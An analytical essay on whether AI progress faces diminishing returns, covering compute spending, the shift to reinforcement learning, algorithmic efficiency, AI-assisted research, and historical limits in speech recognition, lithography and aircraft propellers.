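Test scores don't show how much a developer paid to improve a model. Developers keep most of those figures secret, but some of their spending is visible. A company that keeps buying more of an input presumably expects the next gain to be worth the price. If it moves the money elsewhere, it has found a better use for it, but buying more of the old input might still have improved its models.

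### The disappointing models of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's unreleased Orion had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg reported diminishing returns at several leading companies. TIME collected the reactions. Anthropic said it had seen no "deviations from scaling laws", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said the gains from bigger models had plateaued.

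Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic needed investors to believe in better models, while Sutskever had just founded a company with much less compute than its rivals. But the reports and the denials could both be true. A scaling law predicts shrinking gains, so a larger model can perform exactly as predicted and still not be worth its cost.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow compared it with a trend from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and it did at least as well as the trend predicted for a tenfold increase. That matches one of the explanations Gwern had listed, that Orion got ten times its predecessor's compute when people expected a hundredfold jump.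 But the test is lenient, because GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and better algorithms should have put it above a trend based on compute alone.

GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 times GPT-4o's input price and 10 times its output price. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI soon retired it.

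### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Each GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last until GPT-5, which probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes RL. Around September 2024, they learned to scale up post-training so well that tripling its compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

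Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. If both produce the same gain, a dollar of post-training buys 100 times as much improvement as a dollar of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match the original.

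A developer may move money from pretraining to RL because RL offers a better return, even if the return on pretraining hasn't fallen. Suppose capability equals a·ln(P) + b·ln(R), where P is spending on pretraining and R is spending on RL. An extra dollar adds a/P if it goes to pretraining and b/R if it goes to RL. When R is tiny, the dollar adds much more if it goes to RL, so the developer should keep moving money there until P/R equals a/b. Pretraining has no ceiling in this formula, and its return is the same just before and just after RL becomes available.

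Developers would also move money to RL if pretraining had reached a ceiling, so the move alone can't show whether it has. Their spending after RL becomes expensive is better evidence. Spending on both should then rise together if pretraining still works, but spending on pretraining should stay flat if it has reached a ceiling, even when the company has money to spare. Epoch AI expected both to rise. In September 2025 it thought that post-training couldn't keep growing at the current rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-6 Astra because compute figures for recent models are so scarce.

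OpenAI had other reasons to keep GPT-5 small. Post-training a larger model would have taken more experiments, data and time, and competitors were catching up. OpenAI spent less on the final training run, but Epoch AI estimates that its total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 total went on experiments.

### Falling prices and rising bills

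Achieving a fixed result with AI, such as a given exam score, is quickly getting much cheaper, while achieving the best available result is getting much more expensive. The argument about diminishing returns concerns a separate quantity, the gain from an extra dollar spent at the frontier.

In an invented example, a model's score is 20 × log₁₀(A × spending per task), where A is the efficiency of the design. Between two years, A and spending per task both rise tenfold.

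| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per task at the frontier | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Best score | 60 | 100 |
| Cost of a score of 60 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Gain from another $100 at the frontier | 0.83 points | 0.09 points |

The fixed result now costs a tenth as much, the best result costs ten times as much, and an extra $100 adds about a tenth as many points to the best score. The smaller gain comes entirely from the higher spending, since at $1,000 a task another $100 would still add 0.83 points in year 2. If scores then permanently stopped rising at 100, the cost of reaching 100 could keep falling for years, so falling prices don't rule out a ceiling. Rising bills don't prove there is one, either. But the rise in A shows that developers are still improving the design, at least for results below the frontier.

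Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) built a large dataset of what it cost to run benchmarks at different dates for *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from models that cost more to run. Some of the fall in prices comes from competition. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found much smaller price cuts among models with open licences alone, and suggests that cheap open models had forced the owners of proprietary ones to charge less.

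Ord and Epoch AI disagreed in February 2026 about how long the high costs would last. Ord argued that RL helps mainly by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning. Ord's *The Scaling Series* describes one case where RL slightly improved answers of the same length, and reasoning about 30 times longer improved them much more. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for the longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

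Epoch AI agreed with much of this but thought the burden would be temporary. On FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also warned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models that learn by imitating larger ones, since those models seem more brittle in other uses.

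Epoch AI and Ord were both right, but about different prices. Epoch AI showed that a new best result soon becomes cheap to match, which benefits users. Ord was worried about the price of achieving the next advance, and a fall in the price of earlier results doesn't resolve that concern.

A higher cost per task may also just mean that the tasks are bigger, as a person charges more for a day's work than for an hour's. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes this from spending more compute on a task of the same size. Redwood estimates that frontier models cost about 3% of what a person would on tasks at their 50% time horizon, and that this share hasn't risen as the horizons have grown. If so, Ord's fear that agents' costs were growing faster than the tasks they could do hasn't come true so far. The estimate leaves out the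 cost of finding out which half of the attempts failed.

### Why outsiders can't calculate the return on compute

To calculate the return on training compute, an outsider needs to know how much compute went into each model and how much the algorithms improved between them. Both figures are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, collects estimates of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a developer needs each year for the same result:

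| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | The whole training process | 3.5 times |
| Ho, 2026 | The whole training process | 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times |

Anson Ho, who made or led two of these estimates, works at Epoch AI. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. Algorithms supply about 40% of the combined growth, on a logarithmic scale, if they improve threefold a year, and about 60% if they improve tenfold. A halt in compute growth would therefore be much more damaging at the threefold rate, even if algorithms kept improving just as fast.

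Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data that a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, effective compute would have to grow about 8.6-fold a year. But very different assumptions about returns, algorithms and compute fit the same 14 points:

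| Points per tenfold rise in effective compute | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Yearly growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 times | 2.9 times |
| 15 | 10 times | None (a fall of 14%) |
| 7.5 | 10 times | 7.4 times |

In the last row, each tenfold increase adds half as much as it used to, and an analyst couldn't tell this from the index alone. Knowing the training compute would rule out some of these combinations, but the analyst would still need a separate estimate of how much the algorithms had improved. There is also no agreed way to count the compute. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

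A big jump in one model's scores is hard to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Claude Mythos's jump might reflect faster progress or just an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Developers could settle such questions by publishing the compute used for each model and the score an older training recipe gets when run at the new scale.

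### Data, chips, power and capital

Scarce inputs can slow progress too, and each kind of shortage should look different from a fall in returns.

**Data.** Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told TIME in 2024 that high-quality data was especially short in reasoning and mathematics. Models have since improved a great deal in both, partly through RL on their own checked answers. If data are the limit, adding compute alone should help less than the scaling law predicts for growing data and compute together, and fresh data should restore the gains without any change of design. Progress should also be slowest where answers are hard to check. Models do seem weaker there, but the reason may be a lack of good graders rather than a lack of text.

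**Chips.** Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute soon if current trends continue, especially for the long inputs that agents use. A shortage would raise the price of frontier models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once.

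The price of renting compute should rise if chips are scarce and fall if bigger models are no longer worth building, since developers would then have less reason to bid for chips. Todd saw signs in 2026 that prices might be rising, but this is weak evidence about training because running existing models for customers uses the same chips.

**Power and sites.** A developer short of electricity might have chips it can't power, or have to split a training run across sites. OpenAI's chief system architect said that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any single OpenAI cluster had, so the company trained it across several. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then growth to return to trend, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

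That forecast allows a fairly clear test. If progress slows in early 2027 and recovers once the larger sites are training models, site size was probably the constraint. If the larger sites open and progress stays slow, lower returns or a ceiling is a more likely explanation. Training across several sites would make the result harder to interpret, because the size of any one site would matter less.

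**Capital.** AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to pay for a lot of computing. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). But the companies still depend heavily on investors. If the money ran out, developers would cancel projects even though their own tests still showed the usual gain from each increase in compute.

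Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs also has to slow at some point, because it has outpaced growth in the world's total AI computing capacity. That capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At those rates, the largest runs take a growing share of all AI chips.

Ord expects an "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He told forum readers in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that developers could afford roughly one more tenfold increase after RL compute had caught up with pretraining. After that, he thinks extra compute may contribute about half as much to progress as it has since 2020. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws will keep holding, so his forecast is about what companies can afford. He also allows that someone may find a new way of using compute.

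Developers might also slow down on purpose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the industry to do so for safety. On a chart of capability over time, a voluntary slowdown would look just like a shortage or a ceiling.

### Whether better tools offset harder discoveries

Research has its own form of diminishing returns, as the easiest ideas tend to come first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the equation economists commonly use for this:

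rate of discovery = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is research labour, A is the level of technology already reached, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology improves, so research effort must increase every year to keep growth steady.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The smooth progress in algorithms has therefore depended on that growth in effort. If the field had been at a local maximum, efficiency would have stopped improving no matter how much effort grew.

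AI itself can now provide some of the effort. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each improvement in AI has to make research productive enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in effort, which is about 1
- the proportional rise in research productivity from one more index point, x
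- the number of index points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 6.5

The product exceeds 1 if x is more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate x at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. On these figures, AI speeds up research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

They call the calculation very rough, and other published inputs would reverse its result. With Ho's tenfold estimate for algorithms and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the measured 9%. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold would be about 23%. Faster growth in effort is plausible in 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that its researchers'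 use of such agents was doubling roughly every month.

AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each account for half the cost, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total falls to 55% of what it was. Making that stage free would lower it only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI should help most where results are easy to check. The end of a spurt would look like a ceiling, but progress could resume once AI or a person found a way to improve the other stage.

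### What developers measure

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

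Controlled comparisons have found less benefit. In METR's early-2025 study, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In the follow-up, which METR (2026) reported in February, the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though AI may have had no effect on either group. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because some of the programmers and tasks that would have benefited most were no longer in the experiment.

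Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to compare directly with the 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's capability index reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR believes training compute grew no faster than before. If so, and if algorithms had supplied 40% to 60% of the index's earlier growth, algorithms would have to be improving about 2.5 to 3.25 times as fast as before to account for the whole speed-up.

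Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In an equation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for experiments. In this model, a 12-fold increase in labour alone would make progress 3.9 times as fast. So the staff's figure is less absurd than it first looks, though probably still too high.

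Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the equation to argue that METR gave AI too much credit. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. After allowing for that, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

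The disagreement matters more for forecasts than for whether AI has reached a local maximum, because Anthropic's search for improvements has sped up under either view. But if Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would slow the search for better designs as well as the training of larger models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling compute alone would help a lot, chips are scarce. If doubling both would barely help, good ideas within the present approach may be running out.

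## Limits of earlier technologies

Engineers in other industries have also had to judge whether they were running out of good ideas for improving a technology, and in some cases we now know whether they were right. We can see from their records what a limit looked like before a successor technology appeared, when the evidence was about as incomplete as it is for AI now.

### Speech recognition in the 1990s

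Speech recognition is the closest precedent for the claim that AI is at a local maximum, because a researcher described the field in those terms at the time. In the 1990s, developers judged new ideas by the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Bourlard (1995) argued in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* that this sensible habit often suppressed innovation. Developers had tuned the leading systems for so long that the systems were in effect at a local minimum of error. Almost any sufficiently new approach would raise the error rate at first, so developers would reject it.

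Bourlard said that some successful improvements had at first raised the error rate, in one case to 130%. A system that gets all ten words of a sentence wrong and adds three more has an error rate of 130%. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a longer paper under the same title.

Speech recognition still seemed to be improving at the time. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) compared people and machines on six collections of speech with vocabularies of 10 to more than 65,000 words. He called recent advances dramatic, although machines often made over ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. People's results showed that a much better design was possible. But if small changes were still producing dramatic advances, the field wasn't exactly at a local minimum of error, and Bourlard's claim was a forecast that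 such changes would stop reducing error before machines matched people.

Standard speech recognition systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Some researchers kept the Markov model but used a neural network to estimate the probabilities. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind for transcribing broadcast news. They also fed unconventional features of the sound into one model and combined its output with that of conventional models.

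Developers can escape the trap that Bourlard described by combining models. Suppose the conventional model gives the right word a probability of 0.45 and a wrong word 0.50, while the new model gives them 0.60 and 0.10. The averages are 0.525 and 0.30, so the combined system chooses the right word. The new model can help even if it is worse overall, as long as it makes different mistakes. If adding a second model is routine work, a design that looked far from the current system is only a small change away.

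In the early 2010s, deep neural networks replaced the older way of estimating those probabilities in most leading systems. They did the same job as the earlier hybrids, at first within the same Markov framework, but had more layers and used far more computing power in training. Bourlard was right that a better design existed and that early error rates would hide it. But researchers had been building hybrids since about 1990, so progress required more compute and data as well as better ideas. The networks resembled design 2 in the invented example, which did worse than its rival until developers spent enough on it.

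If Bourlard was right, a disappointing first trial is only weak evidence against a new approach. Suppose one new approach in 20 will eventually win, and nearly all 20 raise the error rate at first. After a bad first result, an approach's chance of winning is still about one in 20.

### Optical lithography and its predicted end

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer. From 1977, experts predicted that this method would soon reach its limit because the wavelength of light was too long to draw finer lines. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why those predictions failed.

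The experts started from two standard formulas:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / NA²

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. k₁ depends on the lens, the resist and the manufacturing process, and k₂ is 0.5. The depth of focus is how far the wafer can sit too high or too low and still receive a sharp image.

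A wider lens draws finer lines, but the depth of focus shrinks faster than the line width. Dividing the second formula by the first shows that the depth of focus is 0.5/(k₁ × NA) times the size of the smallest feature. In the late 1970s k₁ was about 1, and chipmakers wanted this ratio to be at least 3, so NA couldn't exceed about 0.167. The shortest practical wavelength of light seemed to be about 240 nanometres, which made the smallest possible feature 240/0.167 nanometres, or about 1.44 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

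The formulas were correct, but almost every number the experts put into them changed.

| Assumptions | k₁ | NA | Smallest feature at 240 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 micrometres |
| Depth of focus only has to equal the feature size | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 micrometres |
| Better resists and process control, in production | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 micrometres |
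| The same, in research laboratories | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 micrometres |

The aperture of 0.167 was also about the highest possible on the machines of the 1970s, because they focused light with mirrors. Machines with glass lenses came out in 1978, and Nikon and Canon then made much wider lenses than anyone had thought practical. Meanwhile chipmakers learned to hold wafers in position more precisely, so they needed less depth of focus. Henderson concludes that people in the industry had mistaken current performance for an absolute limit, because years of steady improvement had led them to take the surrounding technology for granted.

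By the report's definitions, optical lithography had diminishing returns but wasn't at a local maximum. Henderson plotted feature size against cumulative research effort and found that each advance took more effort than the last, as the theory of maturing technologies predicts. Yet ordinary work on lenses, resists and factory methods kept lowering the supposed limit on feature size.

Forecasts of optical lithography's limit kept failing after her study. Experts in 1994 put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected a successor within three or four years. Griff Resor recalled in a trade magazine that a later industry plan, which didn't last long, had optical lithography ending before it reached 0.10 micrometres. SemiWiki notes that optical lithography reached the 14-nanometre generation of chips, although such names no longer match the width of the smallest line. Extreme ultraviolet light,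 with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, took over the finest layers in about 2019, some four decades after the first predictions.

Better resolution was available as early as 1960, when, according to Pease, researchers drew lines less than 100 nanometres wide with an electron beam. But a narrow beam draws slowly, so it couldn't process enough wafers. The electron beam had better resolution but made finished chips more expensive, so whether it was a better design depended on which of these was being compared. Anyone who claims that AI has a better design far from current ones likewise has to state what that design would do better.

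Beliefs about limits can also be self-fulfilling. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, an alternative to optical lithography. If the industry had abandoned optical lithography around 1980, the technology would have stopped improving near 1.44 micrometres, and Henderson points out that historians could then have explained the limit neatly with the formula for resolution. Language models could likewise appear to have reached a limit if investors came to believe they had peaked and stopped paying to improve them.

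### Propellers and jets

Aircraft engineers had a better warning. Henderson cites the historian Edward Constant's account of engineers who predicted the limits of the piston engine from fundamental physics. Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for a case in which a technology still works well, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a very different technology would do better.

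The propeller was part of the problem. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft as it rotates, so its speed through the air is √(V² + U²), where V is the aircraft's speed and U is the tip's rotational speed. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blade and drag rises steeply. At 20,000 feet, sound travels at about 707 miles per hour. If an aircraft flies at 300 miles per hour at that altitude, its propeller tips can rotate at 640 miles per hour before they reach the speed of sound. That limit falls to 500 miles per hour when the aircraft flies at 500, and to 374 when it flies at 600.

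In *Propeller-Design Problems of High-Speed Airplanes*, Dickinson concluded that at more than 500 miles per hour at 20,000 feet, propellers probably couldn't turn much more than 40% of engine power into useful work. That implies steeply diminishing returns. Other things equal, the power needed to overcome drag rises with the cube of speed, so going from 400 to 500 miles per hour takes about twice the power. If the propeller's efficiency also falls from 80% to 40%, the engine has to produce about four times as much power.

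*Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound* describes an older and much cruder belief among engineers that propellers met a physical limit when their tips approached the speed of sound. The belief rested on an analogy with cavitation, in which bubbles form around a ship's propeller. Dickinson estimated the loss in performance instead of assuming a sudden stop, and made the estimate conditional on the quality of the wing-section data and on blades not becoming radically thinner. This caution was reasonable, as the Soviet Tu-95 bomber later flew faster than 500 miles per hour with propellers.

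Jet aircraft appeared before propeller aircraft had stopped improving. The first jet flew in August 1939, and propeller fighters kept getting faster during the war. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines a radically new technology as one that achieves its purpose using a new base principle. The turbojet qualifies because it produces thrust from a stream of air driven by a gas turbine, rather than from a propeller driven by pistons.

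Changing only the engine would have left part of the limit in place. A turboprop drives its propeller with a gas turbine, but the Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Gas Turbine Propulsion* says that compressibility at the propeller tip still limits its performance at high speeds. Anyone who says an approach has peaked should therefore identify the component that sets the limit, because developers may replace a different one.

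Physics was a better guide to propellers than to lithography because the main term in the propeller problem was harder to change. A propeller tip always moves faster than the aircraft, but suppliers could improve the lens width and process constant in the lithography formula. The theorem about transformers that answer in one pass is more like the lithography case, because it sets a firm limit for a fixed number of steps, but developers can let the model write more steps.

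### Testing the S-curve

In 1986 the consultant Richard Foster popularised the idea that a technology's performance follows an S-curve as effort accumulates, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off near a physical limit. A company that recognises the plateau early can switch to the next technology before its rivals. According to Henderson, Foster's examples included sailing ships, whose speed depends on how efficiently sails can use the wind.

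Other historical evidence makes such plateaus look like less reliable signs of a limit. Clayton Christensen found that the S-curve gave disk-drive companies little guidance about the limits of their components, which often improved unexpectedly. Henderson also cites work by Utterback and Kim on technologies that improved sharply once a successor threatened them. Home iceboxes got much better when refrigerators arrived, and better gas lighting nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. These products evidently hadn't reached a limit before the competition arrived, and their makers may just have had less reason to improve them.

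Sood, James and colleagues tested the S-curve as a forecasting tool in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012). They collected performance data on 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, displays, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They fitted several models to all but the last five years of each record and compared the forecasts for those years with actual performance. In their own model, Step And Wait, performance stays flat for an irregular period and then jumps.

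| Forecasting method | Median error over five years, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change from the last known value | 0.24 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

Assuming no progress worked slightly better than fitting an S-curve, and much better than assuming exponential growth. The technologies had not necessarily stopped improving, since many of them improve in jumps that are years apart, and a five-year period may contain none. When Sood and colleagues added information such as each technology's age and number of competitors, their model's error fell to 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the logistic curve.

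With 25 technologies, the gap between no change and the logistic curve is too small to support a strong conclusion. The data also cover only the best commercial product on one measure, such as lumens per watt, so a flat year might be due to regulation or a company's decision about when to release a product. But the study is strong evidence against treating a smooth S-curve as the normal path of every technology.

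The length of a plateau is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the technology usually improves. Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lighting, which stagnated and lost its lead to arc lighting, then regained it with a large improvement after almost 20 years. By the model's estimate, gas-discharge lighting goes an average of 14 years between improvements, and magnetic storage 1.25 years. If improvements arrived at random at those rates, gas-discharge lighting would have about a 24% chance of going 20 years without one, while magnetic storage would have about a 2% chance of going five. The best AI models have recently improved every few months, so even one year without improvement would be informative if compute and the other inputs had kept growing.

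In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) ask why technologies would follow S-curves if their development depends largely on companies' choices. One possible answer is that companies invest heavily in a technology while it is improving quickly and move to another when gains slow down. If so, a plateau partly reflects companies' decisions to invest elsewhere.

### Why famous cases mislead

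Speech recognition, lithography and the jet engine are famous partly because they turned out well or surprisingly, so we can't use them to estimate how often predicted limits are real. Suppose experts announce 100 limits and are right about 10, where a successor soon replaces the technology. If historians write about all 10 but only 9 of the 90 false alarms, a reader would find that the experts were right in 10 of 19 cases, a little more than half, when the true rate was one in ten.

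The distortion can also go the other way. Astral Codex Ten collects wrong forecasts that growth was about to level off, including years of official projections for solar power and the sigmoid forecast for METR's time horizons. But a list of the worst mistakes leaves out correct forecasts of a slowdown, as well as technologies that stalled without a successor, which seldom have a dramatic ending to write about.

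A fair sample would include every limit that experts announced in a set of trade journals before anyone knew the outcome, and would follow each one for a fixed period. Henderson's collection of dated forecasts comes close to this for one industry. Even Sood and colleagues studied only technologies that had reached the market, so their sample omits designs that failed earlier.

### Lindy's law

Astral Codex Ten argues that if nobody understands the cause of a trend, the default should be Lindy's law. The time that has already passed is evidence about the timescale on which things happen. In the essay's example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, while one that erupted ten minutes ago seems likely to.

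The formula follows from assuming that the observer sees the trend at a random point in its duration. Let u be the fraction of that duration that has passed, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted t years, its total duration is t/u. It will end within another s years if t/u is less than t + s, that is, if u is greater than t/(t + s). The probability of that is s/(t + s).

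The essay's 22% chance that the trend ends within two years comes from starting the clock in 2019. Other starting dates are just as defensible:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years | Ends within 2 years, shorter-tailed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% | 23% |
| Scaling of language models, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 40% |
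| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 75% |

The choice of start date changes the two-year estimate by a factor of four. The essay describes 2019 as a somewhat arbitrary choice. Its rule is to count from when a trend last changed shape. By METR's and Epoch AI's measurements, AI progress last did so in 2024, which gives a two-year estimate of 50%. But progress sped up that year, so the next change predicted using Lindy's law could be another acceleration.

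The last column shows how much depends on the assumed distribution. The essay says a process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has. Under the formula s/(t + s), that is true of the median but not the mean, which is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. For the mean to equal t, the chance of surviving another s years has to be (t/(t + s))² instead of t/(t + s). A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years. Astral Codex Ten says it doesn't know what its distribution means for AI.

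The assumption that people consider a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because they are more likely to ask how long it will last when it has become famous or seems to be faltering.

Lindy's law would still have predicted better than the lithography experts did. In 1980 the standard design of optical machine was 14 years old, so the law would have given it a 14/24, or 58%, chance of lasting another decade. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace it by 1990, but it survived. The law would have done poorly with propellers, however. In 1939, 36 years after the first powered flight, it would have given propeller aircraft a one-in-seven chance of losing the world speed record within six years. A jet took the record in 1945, which someone who had read Dickinson might have expected.

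Two cases can't validate Lindy's law, but they illustrate when it helps. It is a useful check on a confident forecast with weak assumptions, but a poor substitute for a good model of the process. Forecasters have only a partial model of AI progress. Nobody knows why scaling laws take the form they do, but the largest training runs can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips.

Astral Codex Ten argues that sceptics should either model AI progress explicitly or accept Lindy's law. That is a fair demand to make of someone who is sure that progress will stop soon. But Lindy's law is an equal problem for anyone sure that progress will continue, because even the essay's version gives a seven-year-old trend only a one-in-three chance of lasting to 2040.

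### How soon a successor could take over

A stalled approach matters less if another one replaces it quickly. Astral Codex Ten argues in its essay on new paradigms that the next approach would probably start where language models stop and improve at the same rate. According to the essay, developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a new approach could have enough compute almost at once. More researchers are also looking for new approaches, which should offset the growing difficulty of finding good ideas.

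The essay's timeline includes a much less encouraging 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Far fewer people worked on AI then, and their computers were much less powerful, so a gap that long seems unlikely now. But it shows that developing the details and hardware to make a good general idea work can take a long time.

Arthur explains that those details take time because a new base principle requires new parts, each part raises its own problems, and solving them may require further inventions. The turbojet needed a compressor, a combustion system and a turbine, along with ways to cool the turbine blades and to stop compressed air from surging backwards. A successor to the transformer could use existing chips, data and programming tools, but it would still have parts that nobody had built at scale. The chips might not suit it, however, since they are best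 at the kind of parallel calculation that transformers use.

A successor also has to catch up with a technology that keeps improving. The first X-ray machines could print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, which would have beaten the predicted limit of optical lithography. Henderson reports that by 1994 they had to reach about 0.1 micrometres. If language models stopped improving, a rival would need less time to overtake them.

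Change can be fast when the surrounding industry adapts. Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* reports that projection scanners became the dominant machines four years after their launch. They didn't need a new kind of light, but mask makers had to refine their production methods. A new kind of AI model that could use the same data centres and software would be more like projection scanners than X-ray lithography.

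Sometimes a technology stops improving because nobody wants to pay for its successor. According to Astral Codex Ten, airspeed records stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because governments and companies saw too little reason to go further. The rocket-powered X-15, which a bomber carried aloft, had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but nobody turned it into an ordinary aircraft. AI developers have much stronger commercial reasons to continue, as long as better models bring in enough money.

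The next large gain may not need a new approach. By Arthur's definition, James Watt's steam engine was only an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because it added a separate condenser but kept the same base principle. Arthur uses it to show that an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention.

### Lock-in

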